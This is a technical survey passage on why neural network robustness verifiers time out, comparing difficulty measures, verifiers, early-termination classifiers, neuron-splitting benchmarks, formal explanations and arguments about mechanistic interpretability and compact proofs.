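The fourth estimates how many different linear functions the margin is made of. At each sampled input, the researchers compute the margin's gradient, divide it by a constant $L_c$ that reflects the steepest gradient in the box, and round each entry to a grid of width $\tau$. Then

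$$A_\tau = \log\,(\text{number of different rounded gradients}).$$

The fifth, the effective gradient dimension, estimates how many inputs the margin depends on at once:

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \text{average over } x \in S \text{ of } \frac{\|\nabla\mu(x)\|_1^2}{\|\nabla\mu(x)\|_2^2 + \eta}.$$

The numerator is the square of the sum of the gradient's absolute entries, and the denominator is the sum of their squares. The ratio is close to 1 if only one entry is nonzero, and close to $r$ if $r$ entries are equal and the rest are zero.

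All five are easy to work out for the constructed network. Suppose the sample is 1,000 uniform points and the grid has width 0.1. The table also includes a version with 0.34 in place of the constant $\tfrac14$. The last row gives the number of leaves for a verifier that uses triangles and splits on the better neurons.

| | $P = 100$, constant $\tfrac14$ | $P = 400$, constant $\tfrac14$ | $P = 400$, constant 0.34 |
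|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest sampled margin | about 0.61 | about 0.68 | about 0.77 |
| Interval gap | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Unstable fraction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Local-region count $A_\tau$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Effective gradient dimension | 33 | 133 | 133 |
| Leaves | 6,272 | about $2 \times 10^{14}$ | 1 |

The sampled margin is far above the true minimum, which is $\tfrac14$ in the first two columns. Reaching the minimum requires every input to be low at once, which almost never happens at random points. With more inputs, the average in the formula varies less from point to point, so the lowest sampled margin rises and the interval gap falls. Both changes suggest an easier query, even though the number of leaves grows very quickly.

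$A_\tau$ is 0 because each entry of the gradient is either 0 or $1/P$, and a grid of width 0.1 rounds both to 0. A much finer grid would give almost every sample its own pattern, and $A_\tau$ would be about the logarithm of the sample size. Neither value reflects the number of linear pieces, which is $3^P$.

Only the effective gradient dimension changes between the first two columns in a way that suggests a harder query. It averages $P/3$ because each input affects the output only when that input lies between $-1$ and 0, a third of its range. This fits the earlier explanation for the exponential growth, that each split improves the bound for only one pair and many pairs need a split.

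But the last column has the same gradient dimension and needs no splits. The triangle relaxation loses exactly $\tfrac13$ on this network, which a constant of 0.34 covers but 0.25 doesn't. The timeout therefore happens because the triangle relaxation's error is too large relative to the true margin. The interval gap is meant to estimate this error, but it barely changes between the last two columns, because intervals lose three times as much as triangles here and sampling overestimates the margin.

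### Evidence from the five numbers

Troxell and colleagues score each measurement by its timeout AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen query that timed out has a higher value than a randomly chosen solved query, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 means the measurement doesn't separate the two groups. For the sampled margin, a useful score would be below 0.5, since queries with small margins should time out more often.

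The researchers compute these scores over all the benchmarks together, including the 225 queries and two older sets, MNIST_fc (fully connected digit classifiers) and oval21 (convolutional image classifiers). Pooling the benchmarks makes it hard to infer causes from the scores. If most timeouts come from two or three constructions, any measurement that happens to be high in them gets a good score. The researchers also tried more than 20 other candidates, including the number of parameters, the number of layers and the average margin, and discarded many because they correlated only weakly with running time or timeouts. Choosing measurements by how well they fit the results tends to make them look better than they would on new queries.

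Two measurements can also matter only in combination. The unstable fraction had little effect on the timeout rate when the effective gradient dimension was small. This is plausible because a verifier may need to split only a few neurons if the margin depends on few inputs. Computing an AUC for each measurement separately can't reveal this interaction.

In the older MNIST_fc benchmark, the last 16 of the 90 queries have interval gaps of at least $2 \times 10^5$, several orders of magnitude above the rest. Troxell and colleagues suggest that extremely loose interval bounds are the main obstacle for these queries. But the gap is a ratio, so it can be large because the interval bound is very low or because the sampled margin is very small. A margin of 1 with a bound of $-200{,}000$ gives about the same gap as a margin of 0.001 with a bound of $-200$. The first case needs tighter bounds, while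 the second may be hard for any method. The verifiers also don't rely on interval bounds alone, so the gap overstates the error in the bounds they use.

Extreme gaps explain only some of the failures. PyRAT solved the most MNIST_fc queries, 47, and failed on 43. At most 16 of those failures were on queries with extreme gaps, so at least 27 need another explanation.

In oval21, queries 10 to 16 all have an effective gradient dimension above 1,000, and at most two of the five verifiers proved each of them. Troxell and colleagues point out that this is more than twice any value in MNIST_fc, but the difference partly reflects image size, because the effective gradient dimension can't exceed the number of inputs, which is 784 for MNIST and 3,072 for CIFAR-10. Comparing these seven queries with the rest of oval21 is more informative because the images are the same size. The benchmark's proposers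 also chose each radius so that an attack finds no counterexample and an incomplete method finds no proof, which removes the queries that are easiest to disprove or prove. However, nobody reduced the gradient dimension of these seven queries to see whether the verifiers would then finish.

The constructions come closer to such a test, because the researchers can change one setting and keep the answer the same. The input-corner networks have $A_\tau = 0$ and an effective gradient dimension near 0. A dimension below 1 is possible only because of $\eta$, and means the gradient was almost zero at most sampled points. By these two measures the queries are trivial, yet the verifiers slowed down or timed out as the interval gap grew. A timeout therefore doesn't require many linear pieces or a spread-out gradient.

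The constant-on-box networks support a similar conclusion about size. Their later parts ranged from 1 to 50 layers, and the four verifiers that accept these networks proved all five queries in under six seconds on average. The first layer removes all variation, so the verifier has nothing left to approximate, however deep the rest of the network is.

For the polynomial networks, Troxell and colleagues varied one setting at a time and ran α,β-CROWN on five queries per setting, with a limit of 300 seconds. Increasing the number of inputs from 50 to 300, or hidden neurons from 50 to 500, made almost no difference. α,β-CROWN proved all five queries each time, in less than ten seconds on average. The number of proofs fell from five to two when they raised the degree of the polynomial from 16 to 22, and from five to one when they reduced the distance $\delta$ between the box and the known boundary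 point from 0.005 to 0.0001.

This is better evidence about causes than a correlation across benchmarks, but each change altered more than one thing. The box's radius is $0.02 - \delta$, so reducing $\delta$ also increased the radius from 0.015 to 0.0199. Changing the degree also changed the function. Each setting had only five queries. In a separate comparison, α,β-CROWN timed out on a polynomial of degree 21 but proved robustness for one of degree 22 in 34 seconds.

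### One query, several verifiers

Whether a query times out also depends on the verifier. The table shows how many queries of each kind the five verifiers solved. A dash means the verifier doesn't support the network.

| Queries | Number | α,β-CROWN | Marabou | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEAP | 14 | 13 | 2 | 6 | 14 | – |
| Exact radius | 31 | 19 | 19 | 27 | 19 | 24 |
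| Input corner | 22 | 19 | 12 | 19 | 19 | – |
| Paired bias | 46 | 36 | 34 | 35 | 36 | 31 |
| Constant on box | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | – |
| Contractive | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Dominant-token attention | 18 | 18 | – | 18 | – | – |
| Fixed-order attention | 17 | 17 | – | 17 | 17 | – |
| Polynomial | 22 | 16 | – | 11 | 0 | – |
| MNIST_fc | 90 | 41 | 38 | 35 | 47 | 37 |
| oval21 | 30 | 15 | 20 | 18 | 8 | 3 |

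PyRAT solved all 14 MEAP queries in an average of 21 seconds, while Marabou solved two. NeuralSAT solved 27 of the 31 exact-radius queries, nnenum solved 24, and the other three verifiers solved 19 each. Across both kinds, PyRAT and NeuralSAT each solved 33 of 45 queries, but they failed on different ones. Using PyRAT for the MEAP queries and NeuralSAT for the exact-radius queries would solve 41.

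The gain is smaller over the whole suite. α,β-CROWN solved 193 of the 225 queries, more than any other verifier, and choosing the best verifier for each construction would raise the total to 202. On the two older benchmarks, Marabou did best, solving 58 of 120, and choosing between verifiers would raise that to 67. The ranking may also depend on the hardware. Troxell and colleagues ran all the tools on a server with 32 processor cores, but α,β-CROWN is designed to bound many cases at once on a graphics processor.

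A MEAP query has the same profile whichever verifier runs on it, so the profile alone can't explain why PyRAT finishes and Marabou doesn't. The cause must involve how a particular method handles the query. Switching verifiers can fix the timeout, but it changes the relaxation, the splitting rule and the implementation all at once, so it doesn't show which of them mattered.

The MEAP networks also show that someone who knows exactly how a network works can still misjudge where a given verifier gets stuck. They were designed to be hard because a relaxation that treats the two ReLUs of a pair separately may let both output 0, which never happens in the network. Interval bounds allow this, but the triangle relaxation doesn't, because its constraints $h_1 \ge \gamma + t$ and $h_2 \ge \gamma - t$ add up to $h_1 + h_2 \ge 2\gamma$. A verifier that uses triangles loses accuracy later, at the ReLUs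 that compute the smallest value over all pairs.

### Predicting timeouts during a run

The verifier's own progress is a better predictor of whether it will finish. Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025), in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, use it to stop runs that are unlikely to finish. They record some features once, such as the first lower bound, the lowest margin an attack reached and the number of unstable neurons. Other features change during the search, including the number of cases, the share already closed, the depth of the tree, the current lower bound and the time the last batch of cases took.

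Every ten seconds, a random forest classifier, which combines 200 decision trees, uses these features to predict whether the run will finish within 600 seconds. If its confidence in a timeout exceeds 99%, the run stops and returns "unknown". Kaulen and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each benchmark, verifier and ten-second checkpoint, using runs with known outcomes. They then simulated the method on recorded runs held out of the training data.

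The classifiers were tested with α,β-CROWN, VeriNet and Oval on up to 11 benchmarks. Among runs that lasted more than ten seconds, they caught 84% of timeouts on average and wrongly stopped 5% of the runs that would have finished. Total running time fell by 64% on average. On a set of vision transformer queries, α,β-CROWN's running time fell from about 42 hours to under two, and it still solved the same 251 queries. α,β-CROWN lost the most on a small convolutional network, where it solved 969 queries instead of 979.

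Part of this success comes from how the running times are distributed. On the Marabou benchmark (named after the verifier), α,β-CROWN left 307 of 500 queries unsolved, and the verifiers solved only 11 to 15 queries after the first ten seconds. A rule that stopped every run at ten seconds would therefore have been right at least 95% of the time. The classifier did better, with 99% accuracy, but by no more than about four percentage points.

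Kaulen and colleagues also measured which features the classifiers relied on. For α,β-CROWN, the most important features were the number of cases, the number of cases already bounded and the current lower bound. The number of unstable neurons mattered little. The researchers suggest this is because that number limits how deep the tree can grow, and the verifier ran out of time before reaching that depth.

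This doesn't show that unstable neurons are harmless. Each benchmark in the study used a single network, so the classifiers weren't tested on differences in difficulty between networks. And if unstable neurons cause the verifier to create more cases, the number of cases already reflects their effect, so a classifier that uses it gains little from also using the number of unstable neurons.

A measurement can also predict a timeout without causing it. The number of open cases predicts a timeout well, but deleting cases from the list would make the verifier unsound, not faster. On the constructed network, a verifier would show much the same growing list of cases and slowly rising lower bound whether it split on the wrong neurons with $P = 100$ or on the better neurons with $P = 400$. A better splitting rule would fix only the first timeout. Kaulen and colleagues don't claim to have found the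 causes of timeouts, and they write that it isn't known what makes some queries harder than others.

Stopping a query early leaves it unsettled, but it is still useful because the saved time can go to queries that are likely to finish, or to a different verifier.

### Adding unstable neurons on purpose

The most common explanation for slow verification is the number of unstable neurons, which are the ReLUs that a verifier has to branch on. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) calls this number the main limit on speed. By its reasoning, a network with 1,000 ReLUs, of which 100 need branching, is probably much easier to verify than one with 200 that all need it.

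Researchers still use the number of unstable neurons to explain unexpected results. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) tests a way of splitting designed for relational properties, which compare a network's behaviour on several related inputs. On a CIFAR network with a radius of 1/256, it solved five queries, while two methods that split neurons individually solved 16 each. The paper attributes the weak result to this network having many more unstable neurons than others of similar depth. But at a radius of 3/256, the relational method did best. A larger radius widens every neuron's range and tends to make more neurons unstable, so their number alone can't explain which method does better.

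An experiment can separate this cause from others by adding unstable neurons to a network without changing its function. Li and Nguyen (2025), in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, do this with ReluSplitter, the tool behind the competition benchmark of the same name. It usually picks a ReLU that is always active and replaces it with three. If the original neuron computes $\max(0, z)$ and $z$ lies in $[l, u]$, the tool chooses a number $\tau$ between $l$ and $u$ and computes

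$$n_a = \max(0, z - \tau), \qquad n_b = \max(0, \tau - z), \qquad n_m = \max(0,\; n_a - n_b + \tau).$$

Since $n_a - n_b$ equals $z - \tau$, the last neuron outputs exactly $\max(0, z)$. Both $n_a$ and $n_b$ switch at $z = \tau$, so both are unstable. The tool can also scale the two neurons by different factors and cancel the scaling in $n_m$. Neurons that it doesn't replace pass through the extra layer unchanged.

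In the paper's example, $z = x_1 + x_2 + 1$ lies in $[3, 7]$, and $\tau$ is 4.5. The original neuron is linear over this range, so a verifier represents it exactly. After the change, the inputs of $n_a$ and $n_b$ range over $[-1.5, 2.5]$ and $[-2.5, 1.5]$. At $z = 4.5$ both neurons output 0, but the triangle relaxations allow values up to 0.9375 for each. The relaxed difference $n_a - n_b$ can therefore range from $-0.9375$ to $0.9375$, although the true difference is 0.

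Li and Nguyen tested four verifiers on altered versions of four competition benchmarks. On MNIST_fc, the verifiers took more than five times as long on average. In oval21 and a benchmark of residual networks, some queries that had taken less than 120 seconds remained unsolved after 1,200. The alterations did not change the function or the property, so neither a smaller margin nor a more complicated decision boundary can explain these slowdowns.

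Of the five numbers in the Difficulty Profile, only the unstable fraction can change. The sampled margin, the local-region count and the effective gradient dimension depend only on the function, so they stay the same. The interval gap also stays the same. In the example, intervals still give $n_a - n_b + 4.5$ a range of $[0, 2.5] - [0, 1.5] + 4.5 = [3, 7]$, and the same cancellation works for any $\tau$.

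In the paper's example, the fraction of unstable neurons changes in the wrong direction. It falls from 67% (two of three) in the original layer to 57% (four of seven) in the altered network, because the extra layer adds three stable neurons. The number of unstable neurons doubles. Troxell and colleagues had considered using the number but preferred the fraction because it adjusts for network size. In a layer where every neuron is stable, splitting all of them would raise the fraction from 0 to two thirds.

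However, ReluSplitter also adds neurons and a layer, which make each bound slower to compute. To separate the effects of size and instability, one could use the same three neurons with $\tau$ outside the range of $z$. The network would grow by the same amount, but $n_a$ and $n_b$ would be stable. If this network were much faster to verify than the one with $\tau$ inside the range, instability would account for most of the slowdown.

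The experiment shows that adding instability can cause a timeout in a network that was easy to verify before, but not that unstable neurons caused the timeouts on the original benchmarks. Testing that would require removing the unstable neurons and running the verifier again.

The added neurons are also unusual in how they relate to each other. Li and Nguyen count an increase from $2^2$ to $2^4$ possible combinations of active and inactive neurons in the example, but at most $2^3$ matter, because $n_a$ and $n_b$ are never both active and one split at $z = \tau$ determines the state of both. A verifier that detects this relationship would be slowed less than one that doesn't. Unstable neurons in a trained network may not be related so simply.

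Someone who recognises the three neurons can replace them with the original one and undo the slowdown. A program can do the same by searching for pairs of neurons whose weights are negative multiples of each other. The Difficulty Profile wouldn't help either of them locate the neurons, because it summarises sampled outputs, gradients and bounds without identifying which neurons work together or what they compute.

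## What can be interpreted: the prediction, the proof or the mechanism

Researchers use "interpretability" for at least three kinds of work. One is interpreting a single prediction by finding the input features that determine it. Another is interpreting a proof by finding the neurons on which a verifier's bound depends. A third is interpreting the mechanism, the algorithm the network carries out on all its inputs. The argument that verifiers need interpretability is about the mechanism, so results about predictions or proofs do little to support it.

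### Explaining a prediction

A formal explanation is a set of input features whose values guarantee the predicted class, however the other features vary within an allowed distance. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy network that puts the input $(0, 1, 1)$ in class 2. If the last two features stay at 1 and the first varies between 0 and 1, class 1 scores between 15 and 22 and class 2 between 46 and 55, so the last two features are a formal explanation.

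The set of all features is always an explanation too, so researchers look for small ones. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, call an explanation optimal if no single feature can be dropped from it. Their tool, also called VeriX, starts with every feature fixed and goes through them one at a time:

1. Let the next feature vary, together with all the features already freed.
2. Ask a verifier whether the class can change.
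3. If the verifier proves that it can't, leave the feature free. Otherwise fix it again and add it to the explanation.

This takes one query per feature, or 784 for an image of a handwritten digit. The order of the queries affects the size of the explanation. When VeriX started with the pixels that affected the class's score least, its explanations averaged 181 pixels, compared with 294 for a random order.

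A timeout in step 2 leaves the feature in the explanation, because the verifier hasn't proved that it can be freed. The explanation is still valid, but it may be larger than necessary. Wu and colleagues measured a similar effect when they replaced their complete verifier with DeepPoly, which is faster but incomplete. The average explanation for a digit grew from 181 pixels to 331.

The constructed network shows how misleading the extra features can be. Its property holds on the whole box, so the optimal explanation at the central point is empty. Suppose the verifier uses triangles and never splits. A free input contributes at least $-\tfrac13$ to the sum, and an input fixed at $-\tfrac12$ contributes exactly $\tfrac12$. With $m$ inputs free, the bound is

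$$y \;\ge\; \frac14 + \frac1P\left(-\frac m3 + \frac{P - m}{2}\right) = \frac34 - \frac{5m}{6P},$$

which is above zero only if $m < 0.9P$. At $P = 100$ the procedure frees 89 inputs and reports the other 11 as the explanation. The inputs are interchangeable, so those 11 differ from the rest only in coming last in the order. With interval bounds, the explanation would have 51 inputs.

De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) encountered this problem in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, on networks with about 230,000 ReLUs. With a limit of 60 seconds per query, the standard procedure took about four hours per digit image and found no counterexamples. The average explanation contained 452 pixels, all of them included because of timeouts.

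Their algorithm, FaVeX, computes what they call a verifier-optimal explanation, which keeps timeouts separate. It sorts the features into three groups:

- invariants, which the verifier proved can vary together without changing the class
- counterfactuals, for which it found a counterexample
- unknowns, for which it reached no answer

The explanation consists of the counterfactuals and the unknowns. FaVeX also lets the unknowns keep varying in later queries, which gives the verifier a larger set to search for counterexamples. In one example with nine features, the standard procedure finds a counterexample for feature 6, times out on 7 and 9, and lets the rest vary. FaVeX lets feature 7 vary after the timeout and then finds counterexamples for 8 and 9.

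On the same three images of digits, the average explanation had 457 pixels, of which 207 were counterfactuals and 249 unknowns, and took about 74 minutes to compute. The explanations are no smaller, but a reader can see which pixels come from a counterexample and which from a timeout. A pixel can still be labeled "counterfactual" without being needed to change the class, because the unknowns vary in the same query and may already allow a counterexample that the verifier missed.

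Other work reduces the computation the queries need. Bassan and colleagues merge neurons that behave alike on the allowed inputs and add a bound on the resulting error, so that an explanation of the smaller network is also valid for the original. *FAME* (2026) removes the need to process features in order and relies on incomplete verifiers running on graphics processors.

Formal explanations are not much help in diagnosing a timeout. Computing one means running many queries on the same network, and some of them may be as hard as the one that timed out. If the property is true, the optimal explanation is empty, so it gives no reason why the network is robust.

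### Explaining a proof

*Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks* (Banerjee, Singh and Singh, 2024) studies the ranges that a verifier computes for the neurons in the last hidden layer. The range $[l_i, u_i]$ contains neuron $i$'s output for every allowed input, and the paper calls it a proof feature. The margin is a weighted sum of these neurons' outputs plus a constant.

A network may have hundreds of proof features, so they look for a few that are enough. They prune a neuron by setting its outgoing weights to zero, and call a set of proof features sufficient if the verifier can still prove the property after they prune all the others. They rank the neurons by

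$$|c_i| \cdot \max(|l_i|, |u_i|),$$

where $c_i$ is the neuron's weight in the margin. This is an upper limit on how much pruning the neuron can change the verifier's bound.

The ProFIt algorithm tests whether the top-ranked half of the neurons is sufficient. If so, it discards the other half; if not, it keeps the top half and searches the rest the same way. The number of verifier calls therefore grows only with the logarithm of the layer's size. On a digit classifier trained on adversarial examples, at a radius of 0.1, ProFIt reduced 1,000 proof features to 3.3 on average. Removing neurons in random order left 162.

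Banerjee and colleagues find which pixels a proof feature depends on by computing how the midpoint of the feature's range changes as each pixel's allowed variation grows. They compare four training methods. The counts in the table are for digit classifiers at a radius of 0.02, and the last column describes the top-ranked proof feature on both digits and small photographs.

| Training | Neurons in the layer | Average number kept | Pixels that matter most |
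|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100 | 2.0 | parts of the object and some background |
| Adversarial examples | 1,000 | 6.0 | less background than with standard training |
| Certified (CROWN-IBP) | 100 | 6.2 | almost no background, but parts of the object are missing too |
| Combined (COLT) | 100 | 3.5 | more of the object, with little background |

When they repeated the analysis with other verifiers, the top-ranked neuron stayed the same in more than 95% of cases. The ranking therefore seems to depend more on the network than on the verifier.

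The last column is based on inspecting maps of selected images and assumes that background pixels are irrelevant, which is doubtful for digits. Wu and colleagues found that the explanation of a "2" included black background pixels, and they suggest that white pixels there could turn the digit into a "0" or a "3". A proof that depends on the background may therefore reflect information the classifier should use.

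ProFIt's main limitation for diagnosing timeouts is that it works only on finished proofs. A sufficient set is also only enough to prove the property for the pruned network, which can be much easier to verify than the original. Suppose a verifier has proved the constructed network's property with the help of $h_1 \ge h_2$. The ranges are $[0, 2]$ for each $h_1$ and $[0, 1]$ for each $h_2$, so ProFIt ranks every $h_1$ above every $h_2$ and first tests the $h_1$ neurons alone. Without the $h_2$ neurons, which are subtracted, the output is at least $\tfrac14$, so ProFIt discards them all, even though they made the property hard to prove. It then keeps halving the set until one neuron remains. The result can't include $h_1 \ge h_2$, because a proof feature is a range for one neuron and the inequality relates two.

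### Explaining a mechanism

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes asking why a model made a particular decision from asking how it solves a whole class of problems. Mechanistic interpretability addresses the second question. Researchers break a network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test them. Such work has shown that one small transformer learned to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock, by using a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as waves.

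A circuit is a part of a network that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour. An interpretation is faithful if it matches what the network actually computes, but researchers disagree on how to test this. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) argues that most definitions of an interpretation have been ad hoc and proposes a set of axioms instead. The axioms draw on abstract interpretation, a program analysis method that replaces exact values with simpler descriptions such as ranges.

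Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a definition that a verifier can check. They consider a replacement network $R$, a more readable model that stands in for a part $M$ of the original. It is faithful on a set of inputs $\mathcal{X}$ if

$$\|M(x) - R(x)\|_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{X},$$

for a sufficiently small $\delta$. The important words are "for every". Researchers usually test faithfulness on a sample of ordinary inputs.

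In the constructed network, each pair of ReLUs is a circuit that computes $s_i + 1$ and clips it to $[0, 1]$. The network averages the clipped values and adds $\tfrac14$. This interpretation is exact for every input.

Someone who had sampled only inputs between $-1$ and 0 might instead conclude that the network adds $\tfrac54$ to the average of its inputs. This rule is exactly right on those samples, but when every input is $-2$, it gives $-\tfrac34$, while the network outputs $\tfrac14$. Anyone who relied on the rule would decide that the property is false.

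### The argument that verifiers need interpretability

The argument that diagnosing and repairing timeouts requires mechanistic interpretability has four steps:

1. A timeout means that the verifier found no short enough proof.
2. A short proof must exploit structure in the network.
3. That structure is found only by understanding the network's mechanism.
4. The understanding can be turned into a repair.

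Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) make the main case for the middle two steps in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They used different amounts of interpretation to write proofs about small transformers, and concluded that "more compact proofs both require and provide more mechanistic understanding."

**A timeout means that the verifier found neither a short enough proof nor a counterexample.** If the property is false, no proof exists, and the verifier failed to find a counterexample. Understanding the network can help here too. If the constant in the constructed network were 0, anyone who knew that each pair outputs 0 below $-1$ could write down a counterexample immediately, although a gradient attack from the central point would also find one.

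Proof length also depends on the method, as the leaf counts for the constructed network showed, and a verifier can miss a short proof that its own method allows. A timeout therefore means only that one method's search did not finish in time, and is not evidence about whether people understand the network.

**A short proof must exploit structure in the network.** *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives the example of a logic circuit with eight inputs that always outputs "true". Checking this directly means testing all 256 possible inputs. But the bottom half of the circuit computes the exact opposite of the top half, and the last gate outputs "true" if either half does. Once someone notices this, the proof takes one line.

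But the structure can be much shallower than a mechanism. The triangle proof for the constructed network with a constant of 0.34 uses only the weights and the large margin and doesn't require knowing what any pair of ReLUs computes. If a large margin counts as structure, the claim is true but gives little support to the next step.

ARC itself doubts that understanding will be enough to produce proofs for large networks. A proof has to bound every possible interaction between the parts of a network, including those unrelated to the behaviour in question, and each worst-case bound loosens the result. Many of these interactions probably have no structure, but the absence of structure is hard to prove. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although there is no known reason to expect anything else.

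ARC therefore proposes heuristic explanations, which give a best estimate by assuming that there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out. For one of the small transformers that Gross and colleagues studied, ARC reports estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds. But such an estimate can't settle a verification query, which is about whether any input violates the property. On the constructed network with a constant of 0 and many inputs, a heuristic explanation could correctly estimate that a random input almost never violates the property, even though some inputs do.

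### Finding the inequality with and without understanding

The argument that interpretability is necessary depends on the claim that structure can be found only by understanding the mechanism. The constructed network is a simple test of that claim.

A person can prove the property from the fact that $\max(0, z)$ never decreases as $z$ grows. Since $s_i + 1 > s_i$, $\max(0, s_i + 1)$ is never below $\max(0, s_i)$, so no bracket is negative and $y \ge \tfrac14$.

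A routine that adds constraints for pairs of neurons can find the same inequality by calculation. The two ReLUs in a pair switch at $s_i = -1$ and $s_i = 0$. Between these points and the ends of the range, both outputs are linear, so the smallest value of $h_1 - h_2$ must occur at one of four points:

| $s_i$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_1 - h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $-1$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
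| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The smallest value is 0, so the routine adds $h_1 \ge h_2$. The weights also show which pairs share an input. This procedure does not use the fact that each pair limits a number to the range 0 to 1, or that the network computes an average.

A program can also use a different kind of structure. The constructed network is a neural additive model, which adds up the outputs of separate small networks that each receive one input. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) verifies the small networks separately, which takes far less computation than verifying the whole network. Each small network in the constructed example has three cases, so a verifier would need to check $3P$ cases instead of up to $3^P$. It could then add up the minimums without comparing $h_1$ with $h_2$.

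Existing verifiers use automatically generated constraints on networks that nobody has interpreted. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Mueller and colleagues, 2022) uses multi-neuron constraints in branch and bound. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) introduces GCP-CROWN, which takes constraints from a mixed-integer solver. These constraints can relate neurons in different layers. The third step is therefore false as a universal claim.

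The example may be too easy. In a trained network, it is much less obvious which neurons to group, and someone who understood the mechanism might know. Interpretability would then be one way to guide the search, as an alternative to automatic rules. A fair test would compare groups chosen by interpretation with groups chosen by a program, using the same verifier and time limit.

Another reply is that a routine has in effect understood the network if it finds $h_1 \ge h_2$. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals. A verifier that uses the inequality in a proof arguably meets that definition. ARC also hopes to find its explanations automatically, by gradient descent. But if an automatic calculation counts as understanding, the third step no longer shows that anyone needs to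 interpret the network.

The person's proof does have one advantage, which is that it holds for every $P$ and for all real inputs, while the routine has to run again for each new network or box. For example, if the routine computes the full convex hull of $(s_i, h_1, h_2)$, it finds the stronger constraint $h_1 \ge 2h_2$, but this is true only because $s_i$ is at most 1. If the inputs could go up to 3, the correct constraint would be $h_1 \ge \tfrac43 h_2$. The proof's generality doesn't matter for a single query, but for a family of networks or a long series of queries, understanding could save a lot of repeated work.

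### From understanding to repair

The last step of the argument is that understanding can be turned into a repair. For this, the interpretation must be in a form that a verifier can use. A true statement isn't always enough, as the cut $\delta_2 \le \delta_1$ showed.

The interpretation also has to hold on every allowed input. If a simpler model matches the network's margin to within $\delta$ throughout the box, then proving that the simpler model's margin stays above $\delta$ proves the property. Checking the match only on samples is not enough for this proof. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing a single word with a synonym can change many of the most active features in a replacement network, so a match on ordinary text may not extend to small variations of it. Even on small transformers, Gross and colleagues' shorter proofs gave weaker accuracy bounds because their interpretation was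 not completely faithful.

People don't have to trust an interpretation before they use it, though. A verifier can check $h_1 \ge h_2$ as a separate query with one input and two ReLUs, and add it only if the proof succeeds. A wrong guess then wastes time but can't make the verifier unsound. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a similar idea by searching for circuits with provable guarantees.

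In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose a more drastic repair: extracting the algorithm that a network has learned, writing it as ordinary software, and verifying and using that software instead. They argue that neural networks are powerful because of their ability to learn, not their ability to execute what they have learned, so the replacement need not perform worse. It would also avoid the timeouts that occur when verifying the network itself. But a person or program would have to recover everything in the network that matters to its performance, and Gross and colleagues warn that some components may be hard to interpret and look like noise.

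## Shorter proofs from understanding a network's mechanism

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* provides the most direct evidence that understanding a mechanism can shorten a proof. Gross and colleagues worked out how a small transformer solves a simple task, then wrote 102 kinds of proof that use different amounts of this interpretation. They compared the length of each proof with what it guarantees.

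### A transformer that finds the largest number

The transformer reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. It has one attention layer and no ReLUs. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these models from different random seeds, each on less than 2.5% of the $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences. On average, the models give the right answer on 99.92% of all sequences.

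The model gives a score to each of the 64 possible answers, and these scores depend on three parts of the network. The QK circuit determines how much the last position attends to each of the four numbers. The OV circuit determines how a number that receives attention changes the scores. The direct path carries the last number to the output without going through attention.

By examining the matrices of one model and then checking summary statistics on all 151, the researchers found a simple mechanism:

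- The model attends to larger numbers. On average, a number receives about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, almost regardless of which number is in the last position.
- The model copies what it attends to. A number that receives attention raises its own score more than any other score, except for numbers up to about 6.
- The order of the numbers and the direct path hardly matter. Removing the effect of position on attention left the accuracy unchanged.

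For the sequence 7, 51, 20, 50, these averages put about 77% of the attention on 51 and nearly all the rest on 50, so 51 gets the largest boost. If the other three numbers are all 50, 51's share falls to about 53%. The exception for small numbers matters only when all four numbers are small, which happens in about one sequence in 7,000.

### How the mechanism removes cases

There are finitely many input sequences, so running the model on all of them proves its accuracy. This brute-force proof gives the exact value, 0.9992 on average, but takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations.

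A much shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. If the largest and last numbers in a sequence are fixed, a mixture of smaller numbers in the other positions can't do more harm than the worst one repeated. Gross and colleagues prove a version of this for every one-layer transformer without ReLUs. If the model is right on the related sequences that contain at most one other distinct number, it is also right on the mixture.

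The program then has to consider only the largest number, the last number, one other number and how often that other number occurs, assuming the worst order in each case. This leaves fewer than 200,000 cases instead of 16.8 million, and each one is quick to check because the program computes the matrices for the three parts only once. This is called the cubic proof because the number of operations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It takes about $2^{25}$ operations, four million times fewer than brute force, and guarantees an accuracy of at least 0.9531.

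Little of this saving depends on what the model learned. The averaging argument follows from the architecture, and the program still checks the learned matrices entry by entry. The interpretation mainly explains why assuming the worst order loses so little accuracy.

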